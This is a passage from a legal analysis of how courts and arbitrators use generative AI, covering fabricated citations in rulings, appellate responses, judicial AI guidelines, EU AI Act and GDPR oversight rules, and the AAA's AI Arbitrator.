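It also encourages each court to consider defining which tasks its staff may use approved tools for. These are suggestions, and the office called them temporary. Following the recommendation to verify everything would have prevented both embarrassments. Spot checks are a poor substitute, even with an accurate tool. Perplexity told FedScoop that its tool was "1.84% inaccurate" on the day it was asked. It is unclear what that figure measures, but if each statement had a 1.84% chance of being wrong, a draft with 100 statements would have about an 84% chance of containing at least one error.

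The guidance allows very different practices. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes how Judge Goddard uses AI for tasks ranging from routine work to first drafts of orders, and reports that she has written guidelines for her chambers. If she verifies every statement in a draft, she has followed the recommendation on verification. Whether she has also avoided delegating the decision depends on what she decided before asking for the draft.

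### What the Fifth Circuit decided

After the restraining order, Wingate granted a preliminary injunction, keeping the Mississippi law blocked while the case continued. The state appealed, and at the hearing one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. The plaintiffs' lawyer, McDuff, agreed that the matter was serious but told the judges "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order, News From The States reports.

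On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, vacated the injunction and ordered that a different judge take over the case. In the court's opinion, Judge Jerry Smith cited "extraordinarily grave errors". He wrote that Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications" (quoted in Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). Smith also accused the district court of misreading Supreme Court precedents. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but wrote ten pages telling the next judge how to approach that question. It imposed no sanction on Wingate.

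The fabrications that Robinson and Arrington describe were in the restraining order and its replacement, but the appeal was about the later injunction. The fabrications therefore explain the change of judge better than they explain the end of the injunction, which the alleged misreadings of precedent could justify on their own. The Fifth Circuit rarely reassigns a case. It has two tests for doing so, both broadly about whether the judge can still appear impartial, and the panel found that Wingate's conduct met both. As in *DJO v DJP*, the court could rely on what the documents showed and did not need to establish how the decision-maker had thought.

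The panel said little about AI. It accepted Wingate's account of how the errors arose and made no rule about when judges may use such tools. Its most quoted remark is that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". The remark was sarcastic, and it is nearly the opposite of a finding that the judge delegated the decision, because a judge who bends the law to reach a result he wants has chosen the outcome himself.

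Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined the opinion. Judge Catharina Haynes agreed only with the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case, so only two of the three judges supported the criticism of Wingate.

Smith also wrote that the court was "lucky" to have seen the original order. The panel had a copy only because the state had attached one to a motion. Wingate had removed the order from public view because he did not want anyone to cite a flawed draft. His concern was reasonable, but labeling the order "superseded" would have addressed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* records that Grassley had asked both judges to put their original orders back on the docket.

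### A tax judge who volunteered the information

Judge McNall of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears British tax appeals, disclosed his use of AI before anyone had found a mistake. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), the executor of a dead taxpayer and others wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over documents. McNall used an AI tool to summarise the papers and said so in his decision. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* quotes his reasons for thinking the application "well-suited to this approach":

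- it was a separate question of case management;
- he was deciding it on the papers, without a hearing;
- the parties' positions were entirely in their written submissions and the other material before him; and
- he had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest or credible.

He added that the judgement, by which he meant evaluating, weighing up the arguments and framing the order, was "entirely mine".

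These conditions are sensible because they make a bad summary relatively easy to catch. Everything that matters is in writing, so the judge can compare the summary with the originals, and the parties know exactly what they argued. A summary of ten days of testimony would be much harder to check, and might omit the hesitation that made a witness unconvincing.

Even under these conditions, AI can still influence the judge, because its summary can be as lopsided as a secretary's chronology. McNall's claim that the evaluation was his own is believable, but it is the part of his statement that nobody else can verify.

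Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal uses AI after drafting, to check judgments. "It's not judging the case, but it is helping me," he told an audience in London, as quoted in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. This is safer than using AI before drafting, because a tool that reviews a judge's own text can suggest a bad correction but cannot give the judge a first impression of the case.

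### A non-existent case in Johannesburg

Milo, who once drafted Reynolds's award, calls *FJL v TGO* the leading judicial discussion in the common law world of the risk that judges will delegate decisions to AI. That description is generous, because the majority refused to discuss AI and the third judge made no finding that anyone had used it.

A divorce order required a father to pay for the couple's two children to attend private school. He stopped paying in March 2025 and applied in November to move the children to a public school. An acting judge, a practising lawyer sitting temporarily on the High Court, ruled in December that they should stay where they were. The father sought permission to appeal, which suspended the December order. In March 2026 the acting judge refused permission and directed that the order apply while the father pursued his case in a higher court. South African law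 gave him an automatic right to an urgent appeal against that direction.

Three judges of the Johannesburg High Court dismissed the father's appeal on 31 July 2026 in *FJL v TGO* (Wright, 2026). Judge Wright, with Judge Mahosi agreeing, held that moving the children during the school year would harm them and that the father, a wealthy man, would suffer no irreparable harm by paying. The father's lawyers had argued that AI might explain some of the errors in the acting judge's March judgment. Wright thought the order was correct and did not find it necessary to enter the debate about AI.

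Judge Ingrid Opperman agreed with the order but wrote separately. She listed the errors in the references, which both sides accepted and a law librarian had confirmed. Some real cases had the wrong reference numbers, and some quotations attributed to one case came partly from another. The acting judge had cited a case called *Lubbe v Volkswagon* in five paragraphs, but it did not exist. He had also recorded that the mother's junior lawyer supplied some of the references. The lawyer had supplied none of the wrong ones, and the suggestion had caused her a good deal of distress.

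Opperman thought AI was "the most plausible explanation" for *Lubbe*. But she did not ask the acting judge about it, because a private conversation between judges would have been improper. She would not make a finding against someone who had not been heard, so her comments on AI are hypothetical. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had been denied his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute.

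She distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as "a decision-maker or verifier of last instance". An assistant may summarise, research, edit and help with drafting, as long as the judge verifies the output. The reference to verification is the more useful part of the phrase, because it covers a judge who asks a chatbot whether its own citations are real and accepts the answer without checking them.

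Her reasoning about false authorities does not depend on how they arose. "Names of non-existent cases are not law," she wrote, because other people must be able to find and check the law. On this view, the fault would be the same if the acting judge had invented *Lubbe* himself or copied it from a careless colleague. This is clearer than the reasoning in *ARIHQ*, where Sheehan inferred from false footnotes that the arbitrator had delegated his decision.

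Opperman surveyed Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States and found no case in which a judge had delegated the reasoning or outcome to generative AI. That may be literally correct, but she did not mention Wingate or Neals, whose letters were nine months old by then. She also did not mention *ARIHQ*, decided three months earlier, though that case concerned an arbitrator. *FJL v TGO* discusses the principle carefully, but one judge's view on a question the court did not have to answer does not bind other courts.

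### Should one false citation be enough?

Four weeks before the Johannesburg ruling, the Supreme Court of India had taken a much stricter position. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which Opperman quotes, it declared that a ruling based on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". A court must set such a ruling aside if even an "iota" of fake material entered the process, whether or not it affected the result. The court sent the case back for a new decision.

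Under this rule, courts don't have to decide whether a decision-maker would have reached the same result without the false material. That question troubled the courts in *ARIHQ* and the Fifth Circuit, and nobody can answer it with much confidence. A strict rule also gives decision-makers a strong incentive to check citations.

But the innocent party suffers most when a ruling is treated as no decision at all. If the acting judge's ruling had been treated that way, the mother would have lost the order that kept her children in school, because of a mistake she did not make. The father would also have had nothing to appeal against, and his lawyers accepted that the order was valid. Opperman took the better course of looking at the evidence again and applying the genuine authorities herself, because she accepted the father's argument that he was entitled to a decision based on real law. She found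 that he had created the crisis by letting the school places lapse, and confirmed the order.

Her method works only where the reviewing court may decide the case itself, a power Sheehan did not have in *ARIHQ*. Where it is available, her method gives more reassurance than Neals's corrected opinion. Neals reached the same result the second time, but he was reviewing his own work and had already published a conclusion, so he was not starting afresh.

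Opperman separately decided to refer the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers even while they sit as acting judges and afterwards. The body that disciplines judges may also have jurisdiction, but its powers are uncertain once an acting appointment ends. In her view, an invented authority is more serious in a judgment than in a lawyer's argument, because the other side has no chance to challenge it before the decision.

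### Who did what

The table compares the rulings on the seven tasks. Most entries are based on the judges' own accounts or the text of their rulings.

| Task | Wingate's restraining order | Neals's first opinion | McNall in *VP Evans* | Acting judge in *FJL v TGO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the record | Failed on the parties and witnesses | No fault reported | Kept, with AI summaries | Mostly kept, but misreported who supplied the citations |
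| Frame the issues | Doubtful, since the order misquoted the law | No fault reported | Kept, by his account | No fault found |
| Weigh the evidence | Doubtful, since it cited missing declarations | No fault reported | No witnesses to assess | Opperman agreed with his main findings |
| Choose the outcome | Nothing shows that AI chose it | Same result on his second look | Kept, by his account | No finding that AI chose it |
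| Form the reasons | Clerk's draft, made with AI | Included an intern's AI research | Kept, by his account | In doubt on the law |
| Check the sources | Not done, and incomplete the second time | Not done | No fault reported | Not done |
| Sign and answer for the result | Explained to a senator, not to the parties | Explained to a senator | Disclosed AI use in the decision | Not yet heard |

There is no good evidence that AI determined the outcome in any of these cases. The clear failures are in checking the tools' output, and they were discovered because that output contained fabrications that a lawyer or a journalist could look up.

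### What disclosure adds

Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, a commentary on *FJL v TGO*, compares what judges in different places must disclose about their use of AI. Under New Zealand's guidance, judges need not disclose that they used a chatbot, and the guidance for England and Wales is similar. Council of Europe guidelines, by contrast, state that parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling AI assisted with. According to press reports, a draft policy in South Africa would require judges to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made. Webber Wentzel knew of no binding rule anywhere that requires disclosure, though La Pampa's protocol in Argentina now does.

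Disclosing that a clerk had used Perplexity would not have fixed Wingate's order, which was an unreviewed draft about the wrong parties. McNall's use of the tool would have been no worse if he had not told the parties about it. It was acceptable because of the kind of application he was deciding and because he did the evaluating himself, assuming he did.

Because of McNall's disclosure, the losing side knew to check whether the decision dealt with each argument in their submissions, and they could appeal if the summary seemed to have dropped one. The disclosure also put his account on record, so he would be in serious trouble if it proved false. Webber Wentzel makes a similar point about South Africa's draft policy, saying that a reviewing court could test the judge's account instead of having to reconstruct what happened. That is an improvement, but a court can test the account only against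 other evidence, such as a saved copy of the summary.

Early disclosure can be more useful in arbitration, where the parties may consent to the arbitrator's proposed use of AI. Litigants in court don't have that choice, so if they were told that a machine had made the decision, they would learn only that they had grounds for appeal.

A judge also has to know about the AI before disclosing it. Neals could have sincerely signed a statement that his opinion was written without AI, because his intern had not told him otherwise. Goddard warns that interns who learned to write with these tools at law school may arrive in chambers "thinking that's fine". A rule for judges therefore needs a matching rule requiring their staff to mark AI-generated passages before the draft reaches the judge.

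## What laws and court rules require of a human who uses AI to decide

The interim guidance for American federal judges leaves each court to define which tasks its staff may give to AI. Quebec's courts have a list of such tasks that is stricter than most. The European Union's laws let a tool work on almost any part of a decision as long as a competent human can overrule it. Canada's national guidelines, English guidance, an Italian statute and an Indian draft fall between Quebec's list and the EU's laws.

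### Quebec's list

In March 2026, *La Presse* reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment cited cases that appeared not to exist. According to National's *Where's the source for this?*, the judgment was for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. The defendants have appealed, alleging that it includes fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. Nobody has established whether AI was responsible, although Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, states as fact that the judge used it. Saint-Arnaud reports that the episode gave the courts a sense of urgency as they worked on rules.

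From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges of the Superior Court of Québec used nine specialised AI assistants to revise and translate texts, find statutory provisions and correct citations. The court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) explains that the assistants were not authorised to draft judgments or interpret the law. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, though people are often unaware of what has influenced them. The citation assistant produced a hallucination in testing, and a Microsoft update changed how the assistants behaved mid-project, so the team had to retest everything.

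On 31 August 2026 four chief judges signed joint guidelines for the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts. The official French text, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, bars judges from delegating their decision-making function to generative AI "en tout ou en partie" (in whole or in part). It advises them not to use such tools to:

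- reason about the substance of the law;
- analyse or characterise the facts;
- assess evidence or credibility;
- determine the outcome;
- draft any part of the analysis, justification or orders in a decision; or
- look for outside information that could affect the decision and that the parties have not had a chance to debate.

Judges may consider using AI for a few supporting tasks. It can edit or translate text the judge has written, search a particular document, or put events the judge has already identified in chronological order. It can also produce a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony or a document. The judge must check every result against the source.

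Under the guidelines, "descriptive" means that a tool may report what someone said, and in what order, but only the judge may select what is relevant, decisive or credible. This is hard to apply to summaries. A tool that reduces 400 emails about the turbine to two pages must leave most of them out, and it can hardly do that without treating some as more relevant than others. The rule on chronologies is easier to apply, because the judge picks the events and the tool only arranges them.

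Saint-Arnaud reports that judges may use AI to revise or translate text they have already written, and Lee takes this to include "polishing text a judge has already reasoned out". But the official text excludes draft judgments ("ne comprend pas les projets de jugement"). Judges should also not enter notes on a pending case or any confidential or identifiable data. An annex to the guidelines acknowledges that very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these restrictions. A judge may in principle ask AI to summarize a witness's testimony, but will therefore rarely have a version that is safe to upload.

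Some of these limits exist because the courts have no approved, secure tool, and they may be relaxed once there is one. The ban on AI reasoning is likely to last longer because the courts consider judging an exclusively human act, however sophisticated the tool.

The guidelines have limited legal force. They are written as recommendations, and most of the restricted uses are only "non recommandés" (not recommended). But under one passage, AI "ne doit pas être utilisée" (must not be used) if its use has the purpose or effect of determining the legal outcome, assessing credibility, interpreting disputed facts or formulating the reasons. A losing party could quote that passage, but a breach would not necessarily be a ground of appeal. In Chubut, the high court refused to annul a judgment for breach of AI directives, even though those directives were binding. Lee also notes that Quebec's judges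 do not have to disclose their use of AI.

The most useful safeguard is a set of questions in an annex that the courts did not make binding. Before using a tool, judges can ask themselves whether they have formed their own analysis, avoided using generated text as the starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier work. These questions are the one measure that deals directly with anchoring, which the body of the guidelines mentions only as a risk that judges should recognise.

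### Other courts and legislatures

The Canadian Judicial Council's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), on which Sheehan relied in *ARIHQ*, contain one broad prohibition: no judge may delegate decision-making authority to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". The guidelines do not divide the decision into tasks. They encourage judges to consult clerks and use dictation software, and describe language models as powerful tools for research and editing. A judge who asked a tool for a first draft of the reasons would clearly depart from Quebec's guidelines, but might comply with the Council's if the judge then made the decision personally. Eleven Canadian courts told Canadian Lawyer that the Council's principles shape how their judges use generative AI.

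Felsky and Eltis also recommend verifying AI output "to the greatest extent possible", but warn in a footnote that human verification "may not be achievable" as models evolve. If they are right, any rule that depends on human checking will become harder to follow as the tools improve.

In England and Wales, the current guidance is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025), which covers judges, their clerks and other support staff. Its firmest instruction is that "Judges must always read the underlying documents." A judge may use AI to summarise them, but the summary cannot replace reading them. This rule is clearer than Quebec's distinction between two kinds of summary, and it lets judges notice what a summary leaves out.

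The English guidance recommends against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That is no longer true of the best tools, and a judge who rejects that reason may feel free to ignore the recommendation. Quebec's courts and the Canadian Judicial Council avoid this problem because their prohibitions apply no matter how good the tool is.

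The Italian Parliament's statute *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) took effect on 10 October 2025. When courts use AI, Article 15 reserves for the *magistrato* (a judge or prosecutor) every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting orders and judgments.

This resembles Quebec's list, but Article 15 reserves decisions to the judge without mentioning drafting. An Italian judge could have an approved tool draft the reasons, then study the file and adopt the draft, and still claim to have made every decision. Whether that complies will depend on how far Italian courts treat writing the reasons as part of deciding. The article also lets the Ministry of Justice regulate AI in court administration and, until the EU's AI Act fully applies, authorise its use in the ordinary courts.

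India's proposal is the most detailed. On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court's AI committee published a draft, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, with 57 regulations for every court and tribunal in the country. Its central principle, quoted in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*, is that AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment". The draft would permit AI for research and drafting but prohibit its use to decide cases or predict the outcome of bail applications, according to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*. The permitted uses would need prior written approval, and nobody could excuse an error by saying that the tool hallucinated or that its workings were opaque.

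The Indian draft also supports AI adoption much more strongly than Quebec's guidelines, which expressly do not encourage judges to adopt it. Two of the draft's general principles are a "Presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption" and "Innovation over Restraint". The courts' workload helps explain this. Chambers and Partners count more than 93,000 pending matters as of March 2026. Prior approval would let someone test a tool for accuracy and security before judges relied on it, but would not show how a judge used the tool in a particular case. The committee extended the comment period to 15 July, and the regulations were still a draft in mid-September.

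### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It places duties mainly on "providers", who develop a system and put it on the market, and on "deployers", who use it professionally. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8 includes systems meant to help a judicial authority "in researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to a particular set of facts.

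Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides interpretation but does not by itself create a duty. Recital 61 also excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments before publication.

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of the following:

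1. perform a narrow procedural task;
2. improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
3. detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment; or
4. perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. The recitals give indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory tasks, and improving the language of an existing text as an example of the second category. Lord Justice Birss's practice of having AI check a judgment he has already written might qualify, at least if the tool comments only on the language. A tool that drafts findings on liability would not qualify. Summaries are harder to classify because they are preparatory work, but a lopsided one can strongly influence the outcome.

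*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, even a system with a human reviewer stays in the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output.

The classification also depends on what the provider intended the system to be used for. A general chatbot sold for office work does not become high-risk just because a judge asks it a legal question. But under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. On a literal reading, a court that used an ordinary chatbot to apply the law to cases might have to document and test it as if the court had built it. Few courts could do that, so they have a strong reason to use a tool designed for courts.

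### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output; and
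- interrupt it and bring it safely to a stop.

Article 26 requires the deployer to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calls the result a "capability standard". The Act requires that a human be able to override the system, but a regulator can usually observe only whether someone had the job and received training. This standard makes sense for a company, where a junior employee might have no power to reject the system's answer. It demands much less of a judge or arbitrator, who always has that power. The turbine arbitrator could have deleted every paragraph of the draft award before signing it. If the arbitrator was also properly trained and understood the tool, the oversight might satisfy Articles 14 and 26 even though the arbitrator had formed no view of the case before reading the draft.

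Article 14's requirement to interpret the output correctly might also require the overseer to know the evidence behind it. For example, a finding that the supplier caused three months of delay is hard to interpret without knowing what evidence supports it. But Article 14 does not expressly require the overseer to read the case file.

None of this applies yet. The duties for systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, most of the requirements come from national law and court guidance.

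Canadian judges might object to any legislation regulating their tools. Felsky and Eltis write that Parliament cannot empower a state agency to oversee how independent courts use AI. The EU's AI Act reduces this conflict with judicial independence by regulating mainly the product, and Article 74 bars the Act's enforcers from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity. This leaves largely other judges to supervise how a judge uses a tool in a particular case.

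### Does the Act reach arbitrators?

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules almost certainly apply to arbitrators who use a tool designed to help them decide. Point 8 of Annex III also covers systems meant for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", and recital 61 limits this to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. That includes proceedings that end in a binding award, but not those that end in a mediator's suggestion.

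The recital's reference to alternative dispute resolution "bodies" is a weak reason to exclude sole arbitrators from point 8. The word does not appear in point 8 itself, and arbitrators, not institutions, decide most arbitrations, so a reading limited to institutions would leave the provision with little to cover. An arbitrator who uses such a tool professionally also fits the Act's definition of a deployer, which includes individuals.

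The EU AI Act covers deployers located in the EU, and also deployers elsewhere if the system's output "is used in the Union". If an arbitrator in Singapore drafts an award with AI and the winner enforces it in Germany, the Act may cover the arbitrator. It is unclear from the text whether enforcing an award counts as using the system's output.

The rules on deployers also fit arbitration badly. Article 26 is written for an organisation that assigns oversight to suitable staff. A sole arbitrator would have to take on the oversight and judge their own competence. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog article makes a similar criticism of borrowing India's draft. Court rules can treat the judge, the registry and the system as one institution, but in arbitration the lawyers, the tribunal and the institution use AI for different purposes and owe different duties.

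A breach of the Act would not automatically cancel an award. The losing party would still need one of the usual grounds for setting it aside.

### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an older test. Article 22 gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A consumer or employee in an arbitration might be able to rely on Article 22, but the companies in the turbine dispute could not, because it protects only human beings.

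If any human involvement were enough to avoid Article 22, a company could have an employee click "approve" on every decision. The EU's data protection regulators closed this loophole in guidelines that they revised in 2018. They require meaningful oversight and more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must:

- have the authority to change the decision;
- be competent to change it; and
- consider all the relevant data.

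The first two requirements resemble the AI Act's, but the third concerns what the reviewer actually did in the case. The turbine arbitrator has authority and, presumably, competence, but would fail the third requirement if they had read only the draft. *Morgan* imposed much the same duty on the Secretary of Agriculture in 1936.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered how much influence a machine can have before its output counts as the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

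In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in legal protection, since SCHUFA would have denied making a decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that an AI draft could count as the real decision if a judge almost always signs what the tool produces. The analogy is imperfect because a credit score gives the lender a number without reasons, whereas a draft judgment contains reasons that the judge can check against the file. The gap in legal protection that worried the Court is also smaller when the same judge obtains the draft and issues the ruling. *SCHUFA* is best read as a warning that having a human at the last step is not enough, but it does not show that every influential draft breaks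 the law.

The GDPR also helps a complainant with proof, because an organisation that processes personal data must be able to show that it complies. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the decisions, but it had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. In the Yukos litigation, by contrast, Russia had to prove that the arbitrators had not decided for themselves, even though it had no access to their working papers.

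Litigants probably could not use the GDPR to make a judge prove the same thing. Data protection regulators have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, and the secrecy of deliberation would be an obstacle for any other court. But the comparison suggests that the burden of proof matters at least as much as the wording of the test.

Quebec's optional annex is the only text discussed here that covers whether the reviewer looks at the draft or the data first. The regulators' test does not cover this.

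### The rules by task

The table applies the texts to the seven tasks. It omits the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines because they apply one prohibition to the whole decision.

| Task | Quebec | Italy | England and Wales | India's draft | EU AI Act and GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the record | AI may describe; judge checks the source | Not mentioned | Judge must read the documents; AI may summarise | AI subordinate to human judgment | GDPR reviewer considers all relevant data |
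| Frame the issues | Judge only | Judge decides questions of law | AI legal analysis not recommended | AI subordinate to human judgment | AI allowed with oversight |
| Weigh the evidence | Judge only | Judge only | AI cannot replace direct engagement | AI subordinate to human judgment | AI allowed with oversight |
| Choose the outcome | Judge only | Judge only | Judge responsible | AI barred from deciding | Human must be able to change it |
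| Form the reasons | Judge only, including language edits | Drafting not mentioned | AI legal analysis not recommended | AI may help with drafting, with approval | AI allowed with oversight |
| Check the sources | Judge verifies everything | Not mentioned | Judge verifies everything | AI errors are no excuse | Human must interpret output correctly |
| Sign and answer for the result | Judge fully responsible | Judge adopts the ruling | Judge personally responsible | Human exclusively accountable | No rule on signing |

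All of these texts keep a human in charge of the outcome, but they disagree about how much AI may help with the written reasons for a ruling, just as arbitral institutions disagree about how much tribunal secretaries may help with them.

### Reserve the task or review the result?

A rule that reserves tasks for the judge is easier to follow than one that requires adequate review of a draft. A judge can tell beforehand whether asking a tool to draft the section on liability is allowed, but can't as easily predict whether they will review the draft well enough, especially at the end of a long week. Breaches are also easier to prove if records exist, because a single instruction to the tool may be enough evidence. If the rule requires judges to write the reasons themselves, it also preserves the discipline that writing them imposes.

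Quebec's courts rely mainly on the more basic argument that judging is a profoundly human act, which generative AI cannot perform, "même en partie" (even in part). The chief judges described judging this way when they announced the guidelines in Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). A federal tribunal, the Commission de révision agricole du Canada, similarly tells parties that they are entitled to a decision by a human being. This is a good argument for leaving the outcome to a human, but a weaker one against AI drafts, because a judge who tests a draft thoroughly and rewrites what is wrong has also made a human decision.

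Supporters of review point to the harm caused by delay. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales predicts that AI will deliver justice more quickly and at more proportionate cost. A family waiting a year for a custody ruling might reasonably prefer a well-reviewed AI draft next month. Lee supports Quebec's guidelines but calls them a restraint on professionals "applied to a workload problem". She thinks a tool that promises to cut four hours of drafting to forty minutes will be tempting. Judges may therefore be most likely to break a strict rule when they are busiest, and nobody would know unless they disclosed it.

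Judges have long let clerks draft reasons, so a court that bans AI drafts but allows clerks' drafts has to explain the difference. It can cite confidentiality and the fact that a clerk can be disciplined and can answer the judge's questions, but neither explains why an AI draft would harm the judge's own reasoning more than a clerk's draft would.

Felsky and Eltis quote the Canadian Federal Court's decision in *Haghshenas*, which gives a further argument for looking at the result. The judge wrote that a decision should stand or fall on whether it is reasonable, and that letting the use of AI settle the question "would elevate process over substance". That argument works where a court can review the substance, but not for most arbitral awards, which courts may not review on the merits. Arbitration therefore has a stronger reason than the courts to reserve tasks for humans, although the parties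 can agree to relax the rule.

Review rules are weak because almost nobody can see the review, even when a rule, like the GDPR test, requires the reviewer to consider all the data.

Quebec's annex points to a rule between unrestricted drafting and a ban. A judge or arbitrator could use a draft only after forming and recording their own analysis, for example in a sealed note like the one suggested for the turbine arbitrator. This would save some time, though less than unrestricted drafting. The rule would be an unnecessary burden if people can read a finished draft first and still judge the case independently. That is an empirical question, and none of these texts addresses it.

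## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has built a service on the assumption that an arbitrator can judge a case independently after a machine has drafted the award. Since 3 November 2025, the two sides in a construction dispute have been able to have its AI Arbitrator make a "preliminary decision" from their documents. A human arbitrator then reviews that decision, changes it if necessary and signs the award. According to Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitral institution had previously deployed a tool that generates awards.

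### From claim to award

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure, and the association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, fills in the middle stages. Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, explained how the software handles a claim in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, an interview from February 2026. A case runs as follows:

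1. The claimant files a short description of the dispute and pays $2,500, which covers the human arbitrator's fee. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses and the contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes to an ordinary AAA arbitrator.
2. Each side files its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round. The software and the human arbitrator may consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in these submissions.
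3. The software splits each claim into the elements that the party has to prove and matches the evidence to them. It then asks the party whether it has understood correctly. A party might answer that an email supports two of its claims and not just one.
4. The software summarises the whole case, including the key issues and a timeline. The parties comment, and the human arbitrator sees their comments.
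5. The software summarises the key issues again for the arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback on the analysis.
6. The software drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and costs. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments.

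The parties can correct the software's summary of their arguments, but they never see its analyses of who is right or the draft award. If the software invents a precedent while drafting and the arbitrator misses it, the parties will first see it in the signed award. By then the arbitrator may fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors, so the loser would have to go to court, as ARIHQ did. Before the launch, Lisa Renee Pomerantz suggested in a comment published by ACR-GNY (2025), a New York association of dispute resolution practitioners, that the parties' feedback on the draft could help the human reviewer. The AAA may have worried that the losing side would reargue the whole case, but it could have let the parties check only the citations.

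The parties do not choose the human arbitrator either. The software picks one from the AAA's roster. If a party objects on a ground such as bias, the AAA removes that arbitrator and the software picks another. A more troubling provision allows "the AAA or the human Arbitrator" to review or direct the AI as needed, and lets the AAA assign its responsibilities to any employee. The rules don't limit this to technical problems, though that is presumably its purpose. An employee who told the software how to treat a disputed issue would be taking part in the decision without the parties' knowledge.

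A case without live witnesses can still raise questions of credibility, because the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator accepts written testimony, as McCormack told The Verge. If the turbine parties used such a process, the two site engineers' memories of the same meeting would arrive as two signed statements, and someone would still have to prefer one of them. *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 post on the association's website, therefore goes too far in arguing that without live witnesses there is no concern about AI judging credibility. McCormack expected the human arbitrator to take over if a case turned out to need live testimony.

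### What the AAA has published about performance

The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, as Mayer Brown reports, and refined it with examples labelled by experts. It does not appear to have published which awards it used or how often contractors won. This matters because a system that learns from past awards can also learn their mistakes. If AAA arbitrators have been too strict about late notice, the system's drafts may be too strict as well, and a reviewer from the same roster might not notice.

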